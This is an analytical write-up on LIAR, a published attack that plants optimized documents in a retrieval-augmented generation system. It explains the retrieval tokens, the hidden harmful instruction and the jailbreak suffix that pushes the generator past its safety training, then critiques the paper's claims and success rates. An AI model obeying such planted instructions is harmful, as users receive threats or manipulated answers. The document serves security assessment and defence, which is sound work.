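# LIAR: an attack on both the retriever and the language model in retrieval-augmented generation

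## What the attack assumes and which systems are exposed to it

LIAR is an attack on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system fetches documents and a language model uses them to answer a question. The attacker plants a document in the collection that the system searches. The document is meant to make the search component return it for questions the attacker has never seen, and to make the language model obey an instruction hidden in the text. Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) described the attack in *Glue pizza and eat rocks*, a June preprint that they presented that November at EMNLP, a major language-processing conference. LIAR stands for "expLoitative bI-level rAg tRaining"; several unrelated works and datasets have the same name.

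### How a RAG system answers a question

A RAG system consists of a knowledge base of documents, a retriever that searches it, and a generator, the language model that writes the answer. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025), a study of a related attack, gives the example of a user asking who the CEO of OpenAI is. The knowledge base contains texts from Wikipedia, including one about Tim Cook becoming CEO of Apple in 2011 and one naming Sam Altman as CEO of OpenAI since 2019.

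Retrieval comes first. The retriever turns the question into a vector, a long list of numbers, and does the same for every document. It uses an encoder $h_Q$ for queries and an encoder $h_D$ for documents, which may be one and the same. The score of a document $D_j$ against a query $Q$ is the inner product of the two vectors:

$$\Sigma(Q, D_j) = h_Q(Q)^\top h_D(D_j)$$

The retriever multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Texts on related subjects tend to have high scores, so the Altman text scores higher than the Cook text. The retriever returns the $m$ documents with the highest scores, and $m$ is normally 5 in the LIAR experiments.

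Next, in the generation step, the system puts the retrieved documents and the question into a single prompt that asks for an answer based on those documents, and the generator writes "Sam Altman".

The retriever scores a document by how close it is to the query, regardless of who wrote it or whether it is true. The generator receives the documents and the question as one piece of text, so a sentence inside a document can work as a command. Greshake (2023) wrote in *Not what you've signed up for* that such applications "blur the line between data and instructions".

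### Glue, rocks and an invented contest

The title of the LIAR paper refers to two answers that Google's search engine gave in May 2024. Google had just extended AI Overviews, language-model summaries shown above the search results, to everyone in the United States. When a user asked about cheese not sticking to pizza, the Overview suggested mixing about an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue into the sauce. The Journal (2024), an Irish news site, traced the advice to a facetious comment in a ten-year-old Reddit thread. When another user asked how many rocks to eat, the answer was that geologists at UC Berkeley recommended at least one small rock a day. That text was satire from The Onion, and the Overview cited a copy on the website of ResFrac, a geological software company.

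Some of what circulated that week was fake, and Google complained of a very large number of faked screenshots. The rock answer, at least, was real, since Platformer confirmed it first-hand in *Google's AI search setback*.

Google attributed the rock answer to a "data void", a topic on which the web holds little good material. Practically nobody had asked the question before the screenshots spread, and hardly any pages discussed it seriously, so the satire had almost no competition. Google attributed the glue advice to forums, which often carry useful first-hand information but sometimes carry jokes. According to Google, then, the language model had summarized what the search returned rather than making anything up. The Journal reported that the journalist Tom Warren had noted the rock advice also appeared in ordinary featured snippets, an older feature that shows key information from a web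 page, which suggests that the trouble began with retrieval.

Google limited the use of satire and forum content soon afterwards. However, *The ‘Google bombing’ 2000s trend is back* (Roytburg, 2024) relays a report that the search engine was still recommending glue in June, now with a news article about the fiasco as its source. Journalists had added more text about glue on pizza, a subject on which little else had been written.

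Nobody had optimized any of these texts to deceive a machine, but in February 2026 the BBC technology journalist Thomas Germain set out to deceive one with a page on his little-visited personal website. He told Scientific American, in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, that the page ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs and put him first, citing an invented contest in South Dakota. Within 24 hours, Google's tools and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking as fact. The OECD's incident monitor logged the case as *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* (2026).

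This was another data void. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* noted that the search trend for the topic was a flat line. Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, then published a rival article that put her in first place, but the chatbot kept Germain first. He guesses this was because the BBC and a few blogs had by then repeated his version, even if only to debunk it. Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, reports similarly uneven results from a research team that posted about a made-up concept on sites that AI search tools cite. Four tools cited the concept within a week, but the team's posts on other topics were mostly not picked up. Google now classes attempts to manipulate its AI answers as spam.

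A stranger's page can be retrieved and change the answer, most easily when the knowledge base has nothing else relevant. LIAR's goal is harder to achieve because its documents must be retrieved for any question, including those the knowledge base already covers well, and must make the generator produce content that its safety training should prevent.

### What the attacker can and cannot do

Tan and colleagues grant the attacker the ability to add documents to the knowledge base. They have in mind wikis, forums and other sites that accept contributions from the public. They also grant white-box access to the retriever, which means full knowledge of its internal parameters. Their reason is practical. Contriever and ANCE, two widely used retrievers, are free to download, so anyone can run a copy and calculate how a given text will score. (In its list of limitations the paper speaks of "partial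 knowledge of the retriever". The method computes gradients through the retriever, however, and that takes full access.)

The attacker does not see users' queries, the documents already in the knowledge base, or the generator's parameters. The attacker does know roughly what kind of material the knowledge base contains, for example what language it is in.

The paper gives this attacker two possible goals:

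- **Harmful output.** The system produces incorrect, misleading or dangerous text. In the paper's example a user asks about the weather and receives an anonymous death threat.
- **Enforced information.** Every answer contains some fixed content, such as a brand name, whatever the question. In the example a user asks for a party plan and gets a McDonald's-themed party.

The first goal covers two different kinds of harm. A death threat in reply to a question about the weather is obvious at once, and it harms the reader and the operator's reputation. A plausible falsehood, or a brand inserted into a recommendation, may go unnoticed for a long time. An assessor should decide which kind matters for the system being assessed before looking at any success rate.

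### Whether "gray-box" is the right label

The paper calls its setting gray-box, meaning that the attacker has full access to one component of the target system and little or none to the others. The term does not cover how the attacker makes the documents.

The attacker optimizes the adversarial documents against substitutes for the target system. Tan and colleagues assume the attacker has a sample of a "source" knowledge base, whose documents stand in for the unknown user queries. They also assume access to one or more "source" language models, such as the openly available LLaMA-2-7B and Vicuna-7B, whose parameters the attacker can read. The finished documents then go into a different knowledge base, used by a different generator, and the attacker relies on transfer, hoping that what works on the substitutes will also work on the target.

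In their paper on *Joint-GCG*, a later attack on RAG systems, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) list LIAR among the works that "operate under white-box assumptions for both components". They also explain that such an attack can be made gray-box if the attacker optimizes the document against a local surrogate that resembles the target. The attacker then only needs to place the finished document in the target's knowledge base.

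Both labels are defensible because they refer to different stages. In practice, though, results measured on the model used for optimization are weak evidence about systems whose model the attacker has never accessed. The term "gray-box" also does not show which components the attacker needs. In the published threat model, the attacker can use substitutes for the knowledge base and the generator but needs the real retriever.

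### Whether it was the first

Tan and colleagues describe themselves as "the first to identify a severe, practical security threat to prevalent RAG systems", a claim that earlier work makes hard to sustain if taken literally. In February 2023, Greshake had shown that an attacker could place instructions in data that an application was likely to retrieve, and had demonstrated this on Bing's chat service. In October 2023, Zhong, Huang and colleagues, in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, built passages that retrievers return for queries the attacker has not seen. Those passages were not meant to manipulate a generator, but Tan and colleagues acknowledge that they inspired LIAR's method for attacking the retriever.

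Zou and colleagues posted PoisonedRAG on 12 February 2024, four months before LIAR, and they too claim a first, for "knowledge corruption" attacks on RAG. Tan and colleagues cite it as concurrent work. Four months is short for research, and the two teams may well have worked in parallel, but that does not give LIAR priority.

LIAR's attacker needs access to the retriever but does not need to know the question in advance. In PoisonedRAG, the attacker picks a question, such as who runs OpenAI, and a false answer, such as Tim Cook, then plants texts that support that answer. This attacker does not need to know anything about the retriever, because the question shows what the planted texts have to resemble. With five planted texts per question in a knowledge base of about 2.7 million, Zou and colleagues got the false answer 97% of the time on Natural Questions, a standard set of search queries.

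The attack in *Phantom* (Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues, 2024) falls somewhere in between. It also targets the retriever and generator together, using a three-part passage, but it takes effect only when a query contains a chosen trigger, such as a person's name. *Phantom* first appeared in May 2024 and is missing from LIAR's list of concurrent work.

| | PoisonedRAG (Zou and colleagues) | Phantom (Chaudhari and colleagues) | LIAR (Tan and colleagues) |
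|---|---|---|---|
| Queries affected | Questions chosen in advance | Any query with the trigger | Any query |
| Planted texts | Five per question in the main results | One | Five in total by default |
| Access to the retriever | Full or none, in separate versions | Full; some tests without it | Full |
| Access to the generator | None | Full; some tests without it | Full for the substitutes, none for the target |
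| Intended result | A chosen false answer | Refusal, bias, harmful text or leaked passages | Harmful output or enforced information |

LIAR's contribution is therefore narrower than claimed. It adds to earlier attacks an attempt to take over the answer to *any* query, with no trigger or target question, and to push the generator past its safety training. Other researchers have continued with the easier assumption that the targets are known. *ToxicRAG* (2026), for instance, plants one document for each target.

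### What to ask of a system

The attack requires a way to add text to the knowledge base. Anyone with a website can do this to a system that searches the open web. Zou and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents, and they point out that an insider can do the same to a company's private collection. Chaudhari and colleagues note that a spam email or a deceptive download can be enough to deliver a single document to an assistant that reads the files on a personal computer. The assessor therefore has to look beyond the people with formal editing rights and trace every route by which text enters the index, including automatic imports that nobody reviews.

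LIAR assumes that the attacker has white-box access to the retriever, which is possible when the retriever is public. A team that builds a system from standard parts may well have chosen a retriever that anyone can download. ChatRTX, Nvidia's tool for querying local files, uses a public one by default. In-house systems made of open components fit the threat model much better than Google's AI Overviews, which use the company's own web ranking systems. Outsiders have no white-box access to those systems, so the threat model does not straightforwardly apply to AI Overviews, where the incident that gave the LIAR paper its title happened. A private retriever gives only partial protection. PoisonedRAG works without access to the retriever when the attacker can guess the question, and Wang and colleagues report that documents from their own attack transferred well from one retriever to another.

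**Does the generator resemble an open model?** LIAR's hidden instruction depends on text optimized against openly available models, and Tan and colleagues found that it transfers better to similar models than to dissimilar ones. If the system runs an open model, the attacker can optimize against that model directly. A proprietary generator of a different design makes this part of the attack less likely to work, but it offers much less protection against a plainly written false page, which needs no optimized text. Germain's ranking of hot dog eaters was such a page, and it got past both Google's tools and ChatGPT.

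## How a planted document is made to pass both stages

Tan and colleagues first tried to optimize an adversarial document for retrieval and generation at once, judging it only by the final answer. This failed, so they designed LIAR.

### The failed single loss

A loss is a number that an optimizer tries to make small. In the first attempt it measured how far the generator's answer was from the attacker's target $y^*$:

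$$\min_{\mathcal{D}_{adv}} \; \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mathcal{Q}} \left[ \ell_{NLL}\big(\mathcal{G}(\mathcal{R}(q, \mathcal{K} \cup \mathcal{D}_{adv})),\, y^*\big) \right]$$

The formula reads from the inside out. The attacker adds the documents $\mathcal{D}_{adv}$ to the knowledge base $\mathcal{K}$, the retriever $\mathcal{R}$ returns documents for a query $q$, the generator $\mathcal{G}$ answers, and the loss compares that answer with the target. $\mathbb{E}$ averages the loss over a set of queries.

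Optimizers work best on quantities they can change by small amounts, but text consists of tokens (words or pieces of words), and nothing lies halfway between two tokens. Tan and colleagues got around this with the "Gumbel trick", which replaces each choice of a token with an adjustable blend of tokens.

Tan and colleagues ran the method against Contriever as the retriever and LLaMA-2-7B-Chat as the generator. During 5,000 iterations, the retriever returned a planted document for fewer than about 7% of queries, and the attacker reached the goal even less often. The loss kept oscillating. They conclude that the parts of the system "struggle to adapt to each other".

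The formula suggests a more specific reason. The retriever passes only the top few documents to the generator. Until the planted document is among them, small changes to its wording don't affect the answer or the loss, so the optimizer has almost no information about which changes would help.

### Three segments

LIAR divides each adversarial document into three segments, joined end to end:

- The **retrieval segment**, $R_{adv}$, consists of optimized tokens that raise the retriever's score.
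- The **instruction segment**, $T_{adv}$, is a sentence in plain language saying what the generator should output. The attacker writes it, and the optimizer never changes it.
- The **compliance segment**, $G_{adv}$, consists of optimized tokens that make the generator more likely to obey the instruction.

Tan and colleagues print two complete documents, one for each of the attacker's goals. In the weather example, the retrieval segment is a jumble of words about war, sport and food, with nothing about the weather. Next come a one-sentence request for a threatening message and a compliance segment made of brackets, punctuation and scraps of code. The generator's reply agrees to the request and then gives the threat, ignoring the user's question.

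The document in the party example has the same structure, but its instruction is to mention a brand in every reply. Here the generator does answer the user, planning a party with guests dressed as items from the brand's menu and decorations in the brand's colors.

### Getting the document retrieved

With sample documents standing in for user queries, the optimizer looks for the retrieval segment that gives the highest average score against them:

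$$R_{adv} = \arg\max_{R'} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} h_D(R' \oplus T_{adv} \oplus G_{adv})^\top h_Q(D_i)$$

Here $\oplus$ means joining texts end to end. The query encoder $h_Q$ encodes each of the $n$ sample documents $D_i$ as if a user had typed it, and the document encoder $h_D$ encodes the whole planted document. The average inner product between the sample vectors and the planted document's vector equals the inner product between the mean sample vector and the planted document's vector. Maximizing this average therefore means making the planted document's vector extend as far as possible in the direction of that mean.

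An inner product depends on the vectors' lengths as well as their directions, and the attack exploits this. Suppose that vectors have only two numbers and there are five queries, each of length 1. For each query, the knowledge base holds an ideal document whose vector has the same length and direction as the query's, so it scores 1.

| Query | Ideal ordinary document | Planted (0.71, 0.71) | Planted (2, 2) | Planted (−2, 2) |
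|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.71 | 2 | −2 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 1 | 0.99 | 2.8 | −0.4 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 0.99 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| (−1, 0) | 1 | −0.71 | −2 | 2 |
| (−0.8, 0.6) | 1 | −0.14 | −0.4 | 2.8 |

The planted vector (0.71, 0.71) has length 1 and scores lower than the ideal document for every query. Stretching it to (2, 2) keeps its direction the same, but it now scores higher than the ideal documents for the first three queries, although it matches none of them exactly.

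Real retrievers show the same effect. *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas, 2025) measured vector lengths on ArguAna, a collection of arguments. With Contriever, the average length was 8.51 for planted passages and 1.69 for ordinary ones. With Dragon+, a retriever that proved much harder to attack, the averages were closer, at 70.87 and 65.65.

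However, making a document's vector longer does not help with queries it points away from. No vector can have a positive score with both (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the last two queries need a second document, such as (−2, 2). Tan and colleagues therefore group queries with similar vectors into clusters and make one document per cluster, using as many clusters as the retriever returns documents. (They write "queries", but these must again be the sample documents.)

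Both the clustering and the objective come from Zhong and colleagues' *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*. In that paper, the benefit of extra passages depended heavily on the retriever. On Natural Questions, one passage reached Contriever's top 20 results for 84.2% of test queries, and 50 passages raised this to 99.4%. The figures for ANCE were 1.0% and 34.3%.

LIAR finds the tokens with *HotFlip* (2017), as Zhong and colleagues did. Javid Ebrahimi and colleagues designed this method to fool text classifiers. It starts from an ordinary document and changes one token at a time. The gradient gives the direction in which a token's vector should move to raise the score, and the method shortlists the tokens in the vocabulary that best match that direction. Because the gradient gives only an estimate, the method then computes the true score for each candidate and picks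 the best.

Zhong and colleagues optimized against real queries. Li and colleagues tested an attacker who has only documents, as in LIAR. They planted passages equal to 0.01% of the collection, about one passage in ArguAna and six in FiQA, a set of financial questions. With two versions of the retriever Contriever, a planted passage reached the top 20 for more than 80% of queries on both datasets. The FiQA result is more informative because its queries average 11 words and its documents 132, whereas ArguAna's queries are about as long as its documents. The same attack had minimal effect on three other retrievers, Dragon+ and two versions of DPR.

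The optimized tokens also depend on the retriever they were optimized for. Zhong and colleagues found that their passages succeeded on less than 0.5% of queries against a closely related retriever, and on none against one from a different family. Li and colleagues also found success rates of mostly 0% when they switched retrievers. This explains why LIAR's attacker needs the retriever that the target system uses.

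Documents made by Joint-GCG, a later attack by Wang and colleagues, do transfer between retrievers, but each contains the wording of one known question. Even before any optimization, Contriever returned them for 98% of the questions and BGE, another retriever, for 70%. Their transfer is therefore weak evidence about documents like LIAR's, which have to work for unknown questions.

### Getting the instruction obeyed

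Safety training makes a generator likely to refuse a request for a death threat. The compliance segment is meant to make the desired reply more probable than a refusal:

$$\min_{G_{adv}} \; -\log p(y^* \mid R_{adv} \oplus T_{adv} \oplus G_{adv} \oplus q)$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the generator produces the target response $y^*$ after reading the planted document and the query. The attack minimizes the negative log-likelihood, which falls as this probability rises, from 4.6 at a probability of 0.01 to 0.69 at 0.5. The formula leaves out the system's own instructions and any other retrieved documents, which the real prompt also contains.

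This objective comes from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023). (This is Andy Zou, not the Wei Zou of PoisonedRAG.) They attached a suffix directly to a user's harmful request and optimized it only to make the model open its reply with a phrase that agrees to the request and repeats it. A model that begins this way tends to continue with content it would otherwise refuse to write. The replies in both of LIAR's published examples open with such a phrase.

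The search resembles HotFlip. Gradients suggest replacement tokens, and the optimizer computes the real loss for the candidates. In their version, Andy Zou and colleagues considered replacements at every position in the suffix at each step, instead of picking one position beforehand. They found that this made a large difference.

To improve transfer, LIAR averages the loss over several open models, another idea from the same paper. A segment that works on several models is less likely to rely on the quirks of one. LIAR mainly combines Vicuna-7B and Guanaco-7B, chosen because they share a vocabulary. If their vocabularies differed, their gradients would refer to different lists of tokens, and the optimizer could not simply add them up.

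Averaging does not help against every target. When Andy Zou and colleagues added Guanaco models to the Vicuna models they optimized on, success against GPT-3.5 rose from 34.3% to 47.4%, but against GPT-4 it fell from 34.5% to 29.1%. Optimizing for longer did not always help either. In one run, success against models not used in the optimization rose during the first half and then declined, even as the loss on the source models kept falling, which suggests overfitting.

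### Solving the two problems together

The two objectives interfere with each other. The retriever encodes the whole document, so changing the compliance segment also changes the document's vector and can push the document out of the top results. The generator also processes the whole document, so changing the retrieval segment can make it less likely to produce the output the attacker wants. An attacker who optimizes one segment and then the other could therefore make the first less effective.

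LIAR expresses this dependence as a bi-level optimization problem:

$$\min_{G_{adv}} \frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}|} \sum_{f_\theta \in \mathcal{M}} \ell_{NLL}\big(R^*_{adv}(G_{adv}) \oplus T_{adv} \oplus G_{adv} \oplus q \mid \theta\big)$$

$$\text{subject to} \quad R^*_{adv}(G_{adv}) = \arg\max_{R'} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} h_D(R' \oplus T_{adv} \oplus G_{adv})^\top h_Q(D_i)$$

The second line, the lower level, holds the compliance segment $G_{adv}$ fixed and finds the retrieval segment that scores best alongside it. This retrieval segment is written $R^*_{adv}(G_{adv})$ because it depends on $G_{adv}$. The first line, the upper level, changes the compliance segment to minimize the average loss over the source models $\mathcal{M}$, taking into account that the best retrieval segment changes with it. The instruction segment stays fixed at both levels.

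*An Introduction to Bi-level Optimization* (Zhang, Khanduri and colleagues, 2023) compares bi-level problems to a game in which a leader moves first, anticipating how a follower will respond. In LIAR, the compliance segment is the leader and the retrieval segment is the follower.

Tan and colleagues optimize the document's two segments in turn. In each round, the optimizer makes 10 updates to the retrieval segment with the compliance segment fixed, then 20 to the compliance segment with the retrieval segment fixed. Switching frequently lets the optimizer adjust each segment to repair damage done by changes to the other.

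This procedure is simpler than the equation. When changing the compliance segment, a full bi-level method would account for how the best retrieval segment changes in response. LIAR does not account for that response during the 20 updates and corrects for it only in the next round. It also stops the lower-level search after 10 updates, so it does not solve that level completely. In practice, LIAR alternates between two ordinary searches. Wang and colleagues make a related criticism, writing that LIAR "still lacks proper joint optimization" because it fixes the length of each segment and the number of updates in advance.

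The later *PR-Attack* (Jiao, Wang and Yang, 2025) also puts retrieval at the lower level and generation at the upper level, and alternates between the two. Its attacker knows the target questions and controls part of the user's prompt as well as the planted text. LIAR appeared the year before, although Jiao, Wang and Yang describe their work as the first to study attacks on RAG systems as bi-level optimization.

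### What the convexity proof establishes

In LIAR's published training run, the retrieval rate rose to about 80% within the first 1,000 iterations, while the goal rate climbed more slowly to about 60%. The loss dropped steeply, leveled off and then rose slightly. Tan and colleagues attribute the late rise to "fine-tuning efforts", but it could also have come from updates to the retrieval segment undoing some of the progress on compliance.

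To support this run with theory, they cite the review by Zhang and colleagues for the claim that a bi-level problem converges if its lower level is convex, and prove that LIAR's lower level is convex. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. An optimizer that keeps moving downhill on such a function cannot get stuck in a valley that is not the lowest.

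The proof treats the document's vector $h_D(D_{adv})$ as the variable. The retrieval score is an inner product with that vector, so it is linear in the vector and therefore convex. The argument is correct, but it holds for any retriever that uses inner products, whatever the attacker does.

The attacker, however, chooses tokens rather than the vector itself, and the encoder, a neural network, turns those tokens into a vector in a highly nonlinear way. Convexity is defined using the points between any two points, but there is no text halfway between two texts. The proof therefore does not cover LIAR's search, which can stop at a document that no single token replacement improves even though a much better document exists.

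Even if the attacker could choose the vector freely, the lower level would have no best solution, which is a problem for the argument. In the example above, (4, 4) scores twice as much as (2, 2), and (8, 8) scores twice as much as (4, 4). Zhang and colleagues restrict their review to problems whose lower level has exactly one solution, and they mostly assume strong convexity, which a linear function lacks.

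They also do not claim that convexity is enough. In one of their examples, both levels are convex, but a constraint forces $\theta$ and $\phi$ to be equal, so the upper-level objective $\theta^2 - \theta\phi - \phi^2$ becomes $-\theta^2$, which is not convex.

The evidence that LIAR's search works is therefore experimental. The search found effective documents in the training run, but it is not guaranteed to do so for another retriever or generator, or to find the best possible documents. A failed run against a particular system does not prove that the system is safe.

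### Whether joint optimization had to fail

Tan and colleagues cite the failure of the first attempt as the reason for separating the objectives, and conclude that jointly optimizing against the retriever and the generator is ineffective. But LIAR also uses a different search method from the first attempt, replacing tokens one at a time instead of using the Gumbel trick.

Andy Zou and colleagues had already compared these kinds of search, without a retriever, on LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, the generator in the failed attempt. An optimizer based on the Gumbel trick produced a suffix that worked on none of their 100 held-out harmful requests, while their own token-replacement method produced one that worked on 84%. That attempt might therefore have failed at the generation stage even if the retriever had returned the planted document every time.

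Joint-GCG shows that a different joint method can succeed. Wang and colleagues compute one gradient for the retriever and one for the generator, and combine them before choosing each replacement token:

$$G_{joint} = (1 - \alpha)\, G_{gen} + \alpha\, G''_{ret}$$

Here $G_{gen}$ and $G''_{ret}$ are the gradients from the generator and the retriever, and the weight $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the retriever's gradient counts. Unlike the failed attempt, this method gives the optimizer a direct signal about retrieval even when the document is far from the top results. It also accounts for a replacement's effects on both the retriever and the generator before making it, which LIAR does not do.

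The retriever and the generator are hard to attack together because they have different vocabularies and divide text into tokens differently. Joint-GCG first learns a mapping between the vocabularies from the tokens they share. It then spreads the retriever's gradient over individual characters and reassembles it to fit the generator's tokens. During the search, it recalculates $\alpha$ from the planted document's lead over the best ordinary document.

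The combined search scored higher than LIAR in most of Wang and colleagues' tests, though LIAR closed much of the gap when they gave it twice as many steps. Optimizing for both stages at once is therefore possible, and may be more efficient than alternating between them.

These tests do not show that it would work on LIAR's own problem. In most of them, the attacker knew the question and planted a document written for it, so retrieval was easy from the start. To make one document serve many questions containing the same trigger word, Wang and colleagues first ran 256 steps on the retriever alone before starting the joint search.

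## How to read the measured success rates

Tan and colleagues report success rates for LIAR ranging from almost zero to about 90%. The highest rates are for systems that use Contriever as the retriever and, apparently, a generator that the attacker could optimize against directly.

### What counts as a success

Tan and colleagues took their hidden instructions from AdvBench, a test set that Andy Zou and colleagues built for their attack on language models. It contains 520 harmful instructions and 574 harmful strings (pieces of text), both on subjects such as cybercrime, threats and misinformation.

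LIAR planted documents in five public collections: Natural Questions, FiQA, MS MARCO (Bing search queries with passages from the web), HotpotQA (questions that take more than one document to answer) and Quora (questions from the Quora website). By default, it planted five documents and used Contriever as the retriever, which returned five documents per query. It also tested two other retrievers, ANCE and a version of Contriever trained further on MS MARCO.

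Tan and colleagues counted a trial as a success if the generator gave an unsafe response, which they judged by text matching and by hand. They define the attack success rate as the number of unsafe responses divided by the number of user queries, but every rate in their tables matches a whole number divided by 520 or 574, so the unit seems to be the harmful instruction. If so, a rate of 76.5% means that 398 of the 520 instructions worked, not that 76.5% of users would receive a harmful answer. They do not explain which user queries they paired with which instructions. An attacker needs only one instruction that works, so an average over 520 could understate the danger from someone who tries several and plants the best.

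These experiments measure whether the generator obeys an instruction that its safety training should make it refuse, not whether it repeats a planted falsehood. Getting it to repeat a falsehood is usually much easier. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) tested a text that combined a plain instruction to give a chosen wrong answer with the user's question, which was included so that the retriever would return the text. With GPT-4o-mini as the generator, this unoptimized text worked for 94% of the target questions on Natural Questions. A low success rate for LIAR is therefore not evidence that a system resists false documents.

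LIAR reports no success rate for the attacker's other goal, enforced information. The only evidence for it is the example of the McDonald's-themed party. The caption of the main results table mentions both goals, but both halves of the table use harmful text from AdvBench. The harmful strings come closest to testing enforced information because they test for particular wording, and their success rates are lower than those for harmful instructions (52.3% against 58.5% in the best case). A brand name could well be easier to insert than a harmful string, since safety training does not teach a model to refuse it.

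### What each part of the document adds

In an ablation test, researchers remove one part of a method to see how much it contributes. Tan and colleagues did this on Natural Questions and MS MARCO. These are the results for Natural Questions:

| Version of the attack | Retrieval rate | Goal rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full LIAR | 87.4% | 76.5% | 76.5% |
| Without the retrieval attack | 4.1% | 92.9% | 1.35% |
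| Without the compliance segment | 91.5% | 0% | 0% |
| The earlier single-loss method | 7.0% | 4.6% | 4.6% |

Without the retrieval attack, only 7 of the 520 instructions worked. Without the compliance segment, which Tan and colleagues call the "jailbreak prompt" here, the retriever returned the documents slightly more often, but no instruction worked. These were instructions a model would normally refuse, so an instruction to mention a brand might work without the compliance segment.

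The goal-rate column appears to mix two measures. When Tan and colleagues removed the retrieval attack, the retriever almost never returned a planted document, so the 92.9% goal rate can only be the share of cases in which the generator obeyed a planted document it received. For full LIAR, the goal rate equals the success rate, so it must be a share of all trials, including those where retrieval failed.

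Dividing the 76.5% success rate by the 87.4% retrieval rate shows that about 88% of retrieved documents led to a harmful answer, which is closer to the 92.9%. The MS MARCO results, with 82.5% retrieved and 72.9% successful, also give 88%. So once the retriever returns a LIAR document, the generator usually produces a harmful answer, and adding the retrieval segment seems to lower that rate by only about five points.

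The figures in one row are still inconsistent. If the generator follows 92.9% of the planted documents it receives, a retrieval rate of 4.1% should produce a success rate of about 3.8%, nearly three times the reported 1.35%. Ordinary documents in the same prompt may have weakened the planted one's effect, but Tan and colleagues do not discuss the gap.

### From the attacker's model to another model

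The next table gives success rates on Natural Questions for generators that the attacker did not optimize against. The columns show which source models the attacker used.

| Target generator | LLaMA-2-7B | Vicuna-7B | Vicuna-7B and Guanaco-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 37.9% | 36.5% | 58.5% |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 38.7% | 31.9% | 55.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.0% | 17.1% | 29.4% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | not reported | not reported | 26.3% |
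| GPT-4 | not reported | not reported | 16.7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | not reported | not reported | 2.9% |

Optimizing against two models instead of one raised the success rates by more than half, but they were still much lower for models outside the LLaMA family, which includes both Vicuna and Guanaco. Claude 3 Haiku followed 15 of the 520 instructions.

The drop in success rate from Vicuna-13B to the commercial models supports Tan and colleagues' conclusion that the attack transfers best between similar models. The example they give is weaker evidence. Documents optimized on LLaMA-2-7B worked on LLaMA-2-13B for 38.7% of instructions and on Vicuna-13B for 37.9%, a difference of four instructions. When the documents were made from MS MARCO, the attack worked more often on Vicuna-13B than on LLaMA-2-13B.

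No generator in this table reaches 60%, but the ablation gives 76.5%, probably because it used a model available to the attacker. Tan and colleagues do not name the ablation's generator, but they used LLaMA-2-7B, one of their source models, in separate tests of segment length and number of documents. Success in those tests ranged from about 75% to 90%. Two planted documents were enough for about 75%, and lengthening either optimized segment from 10 to 50 tokens added between two and eight points.

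The table of defenses gives the attack a success rate of 86.5% on Natural Questions when no defense is used, ten points above the 76.5% in the ablation. Tan and colleagues do not explain the difference, and they do not name the generator in that table either. Both figures are too high to fit the transfer results but plausible for a model whose parameters the attacker can read.

An assessor whose system runs an open model should therefore expect roughly the higher success rates if the retriever is as weak as Contriever. The transfer results are the relevant ones for a closed model.

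### From one knowledge base to another

Moving documents to a different knowledge base reduces the attack's success much less than moving them to a different model. Documents made from Natural Questions scored 71.7% on MS MARCO, 77.1% on HotpotQA, 70.8% on FiQA and 72.7% on Quora. Tan and colleagues describe these as retrieval rates, but each corresponds to a whole number out of 520, unlike the retrieval rates in the ablation, so they look like attack success rates. If so, the comparable figure for Natural Questions is 76.5%, and changing the knowledge base lowered the success rate by at most six points.

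A real attacker usually has to make the documents with a different model and knowledge base from the ones being attacked. The 58.5% success rate for Vicuna-13B is for documents made from Natural Questions and planted in the same knowledge base. When Tan and colleagues planted them in MS MARCO instead, the rate was 51.3%.

They also write that HotpotQA and FiQA tend to be less affected than Natural Questions and MS MARCO. This is true of FiQA but not of HotpotQA. For harmful instructions, documents made from Natural Questions had higher success rates on HotpotQA than on MS MARCO with every combination of models. In the main results, the success rate was always highest on the knowledge base that supplied the sample documents, and HotpotQA came second or tied for second. This suggests an advantage from attacking the collection that supplied the samples, more than a difference in how vulnerable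 the collections are.

In the harmful-string results, the success rate on HotpotQA is identical to four decimal places to the rate on the home knowledge base in all 12 rows where the attacker optimized on a single model. Two different collections could produce the same count once or twice by chance, but 12 times is very unlikely. Tan and colleagues do not comment on this pattern, and small differences between knowledge bases in that table deserve little weight.

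Standard test collections may also overstate how well attacks work in general. Zhang and colleagues found that for most of their questions, Natural Questions supplied only one correct text among the top five results. When they added many more correct texts, the success rate of the black-box version of PoisonedRAG fell from 62% to 11%, and then to 3% when they added even more. They did not test LIAR. Its instruction does not compete with a correct answer in the same way, but its documents would still have to outrank the extra texts.

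### Why Contriever is the easiest target

Tan and colleagues compared the three retrievers in a bar chart, so these figures are approximate:

| Retriever | Natural Questions | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|
| Contriever | over 80% | 75% |
| Contriever trained further on MS MARCO | 50% | 15% |
| ANCE | 20% | almost 0% |

Contriever was the default in the other experiments, so LIAR's best-known numbers describe the weakest of the three.

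Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, tested nine retrievers with a stronger search method and also found Contriever "abnormally vulnerable". One factor they identify is its use of the inner product, which can give longer vectors higher scores, whereas cosine similarity, the common alternative, compares only directions. In their tests with Contriever, a plain malicious statement scored 0.46 on average against a query, and an optimized passage scored 3.45. Zhang and colleagues also found that attacks worked better against inner products than against cosine similarity.

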